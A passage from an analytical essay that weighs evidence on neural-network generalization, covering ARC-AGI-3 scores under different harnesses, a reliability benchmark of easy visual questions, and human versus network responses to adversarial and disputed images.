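A rise from about 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks can't cope with unfamiliar rules. It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's version of that claim, because the games require learning how a world works and planning within it, abilities he says language models lack. He could fairly answer that a grid with fixed rules is very different from a physical setting such as a kitchen.

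Marcus's defenders can respond in two ways. First, they can question whether the games were new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, concedes that even carefully built static puzzles became open to overfitting once developers aimed training data at them. Developers could likewise generate thousands of small games in the same style. Second, defenders can point to how Astra plays. It kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, recording objects, their lengths and the exact order of moves. That looks a lot like the symbol manipulation Marcus wanted, but he wanted engineers to add it, and here a trained network came up with the notation during play. This weakens his claim about what networks can't learn more than his claim that symbols are useful.

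### Where the 99.9% comes from

Astra's more famous score on the same games, 99.9%, came from a different harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes its moves back. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when a game runs long.

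| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. It also explains that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from two different harnesses.

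Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute the score to heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation doesn't fit well with ARC Prize's description, in which the adapter gives the model no information about the games. The adapter mostly keeps the model from losing track of its reasoning, a problem human players don't have. By Firestone's reasoning, the adapter could be a fairer test of what Astra can do than the Standard harness, though the Standard harness is the fairer way to rank companies.

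The older model gained from the same change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history was condensed.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the published games in the official test and 95.35% with this harness. Zeng and colleagues reported the higher figure themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified it. They also reran games that had gone badly, at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Even so, such a large gain with unchanged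 weights is hard to reconcile with the scaling view, because nobody added training data or enlarged the network. It is also hard to reconcile with Marcus's view, since most of the ability must already have been in the weights, though the harness brought it out by having the model write programs.

With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that models would still need more trial and error than people even after they could finish the games.

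None of this is strong evidence about reliability. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. A player who makes a wrong move usually loses one action and learns something from it, but a robotaxi that drives into a flooded road to test its depth may not be able to drive out.

### Getting easy questions right every time

A newer test measures reliability directly. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

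The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Given four attempts, they got every question right at least once. But when a model had to be right on every attempt at every variant in a group, they averaged 85.8%.

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get all sixteen answers in a group right only 61% of the time. The actual share of all-correct groups is much higher, so the errors cluster in particular groups, but only partly, because complete clustering would put the share close to 97%.

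Interpolation poorly explains this pattern, because a question can't lie outside a model's training on the second attempt if it didn't on the first. The scaling view fits the results better, at least in part. Among 12 leading and cheaper models from three companies, the share of groups with no errors ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Kelly (2026) also reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM reliability* that frontier models made significant progress over six months. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text.

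Kelly and colleagues chose their seed questions partly because at least one of five models had got them wrong in May or June. The scores therefore understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions, and some of the later progress was to be expected, as with ImageNet-A. The comparison with humans is also imprecise. Most people can answer the questions, but a person wouldn't necessarily get all sixteen right, because people make mistakes even on simple tasks like counting coins.

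### People under attack

The complaint about standards can also be tested, because it implies that people would look more like machines if researchers tested both in the same way. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues added a stage to neural networks that blurred the input roughly as the eye does, then made adversarial images that fooled several networks at once. People saw each image for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two labels. The attack shifted their choices towards the attacker's label. The same pattern of changes had less effect when turned upside down, so the added noise alone didn't explain the shift. But the shifts were modest, and the changes to the images were several times larger than the usual limit for ImageNet.

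Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported in 2023 that attacks generated with an adversarially trained network changed people's answers, often drastically, even when people had longer to look. Attacks of the same size from ordinary networks barely affected people. So some fairly small changes to a picture can move it from one category to another for people too, and adversarially trained networks have learned some of these changes.

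It is less clear that these people made a mistake. If a modest change to a picture of a dog makes nearly everyone see a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable answer. About a quarter of the errors that the best CIFAR-10 network makes under attack are due to the same problem, but changing the standard can't explain why an undefended network scores 0%.

The gap between people and networks has narrowed on ordinary distortions. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including blurred images, silhouettes and sketches. The best networks matched or beat people on most sets, though people saw each picture only briefly, which lowered their scores. The best networks had generally trained on far more data than the others, as believers in scale would predict.

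Equal accuracy still left a difference in which pictures each got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that chance would produce. If two observers are each right 80% of the time, chance alone gives 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Agreement on 84% of pictures would make $\kappa$ equal to 0.5. Networks agreed with one another far more than they agreed with people, although training on much more data often brought them closer to people.

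### Robust networks that sort pictures differently

The finding by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that adversarial training might teach networks to divide up the visual world as people do. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, reported a harder test of that idea. They took four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. An image generator proposed pictures, and a search program adjusted the generator's inputs to lower

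$$-\log p_1(\text{lion}\mid x)-\log p_2(\text{race car}\mid x),$$

which is small only when one network is sure of a lion and the other is sure of a race car. Using eight classes and every pairing of the four networks, they kept 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

People mostly agreed with each other, and the majority vote of the other viewers matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. Each network's labels for the pictures designed around it matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

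The coin-flip figure is less bad than it sounds, because the four networks' scores have to average exactly 50%. On every picture, two networks disagree and a person must side with one of them. The experiment could still have found one network that scored well above the others, but it didn't. Reznik and colleagues calculate that a network that matched typical human judgement would have scored about 86% even on pictures aimed at it, leaving the other three with an average of about 38%.

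Their more informative result comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on everyday photographs, because these pictures are still ones that robust networks tend to disagree about. But the experiment meets most of Firestone's conditions. People and networks chose between the same two labels, people could look for as long as they liked, and nothing depended on detail too fine to see. Unfair tests alone do not readily explain the 14-point gap that remained.

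Scale doesn't obviously explain it either. Across the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with network size or with accuracy on intact or attacked images, though 17 networks is too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Reznik and colleagues suggest that robustness didn't help because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and doesn't constrain where the boundary between lions and race cars falls further out.

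Researchers can search for the pictures that a particular network gets most wrong, but nobody can yet run that search on a particular person's brain. Each of us may have our own blind spots that no experiment has found. That is a good reason, when comparing networks with people, to give more weight to the 17 networks that the search didn't target than to the four that it did.

Other training objectives may do better. Reznik and colleagues cite work by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), who turned image generators into classifiers by testing which label best accounts for a picture. These classifiers relied on shape much as people do, came close to human accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, and made errors that resembled people's. Nobody has yet tried them on pictures like the 1,008. Success there would count against Marcus, because image generators are also deep networks, and a different training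 objective would have fixed the problem without any added symbolic machinery.
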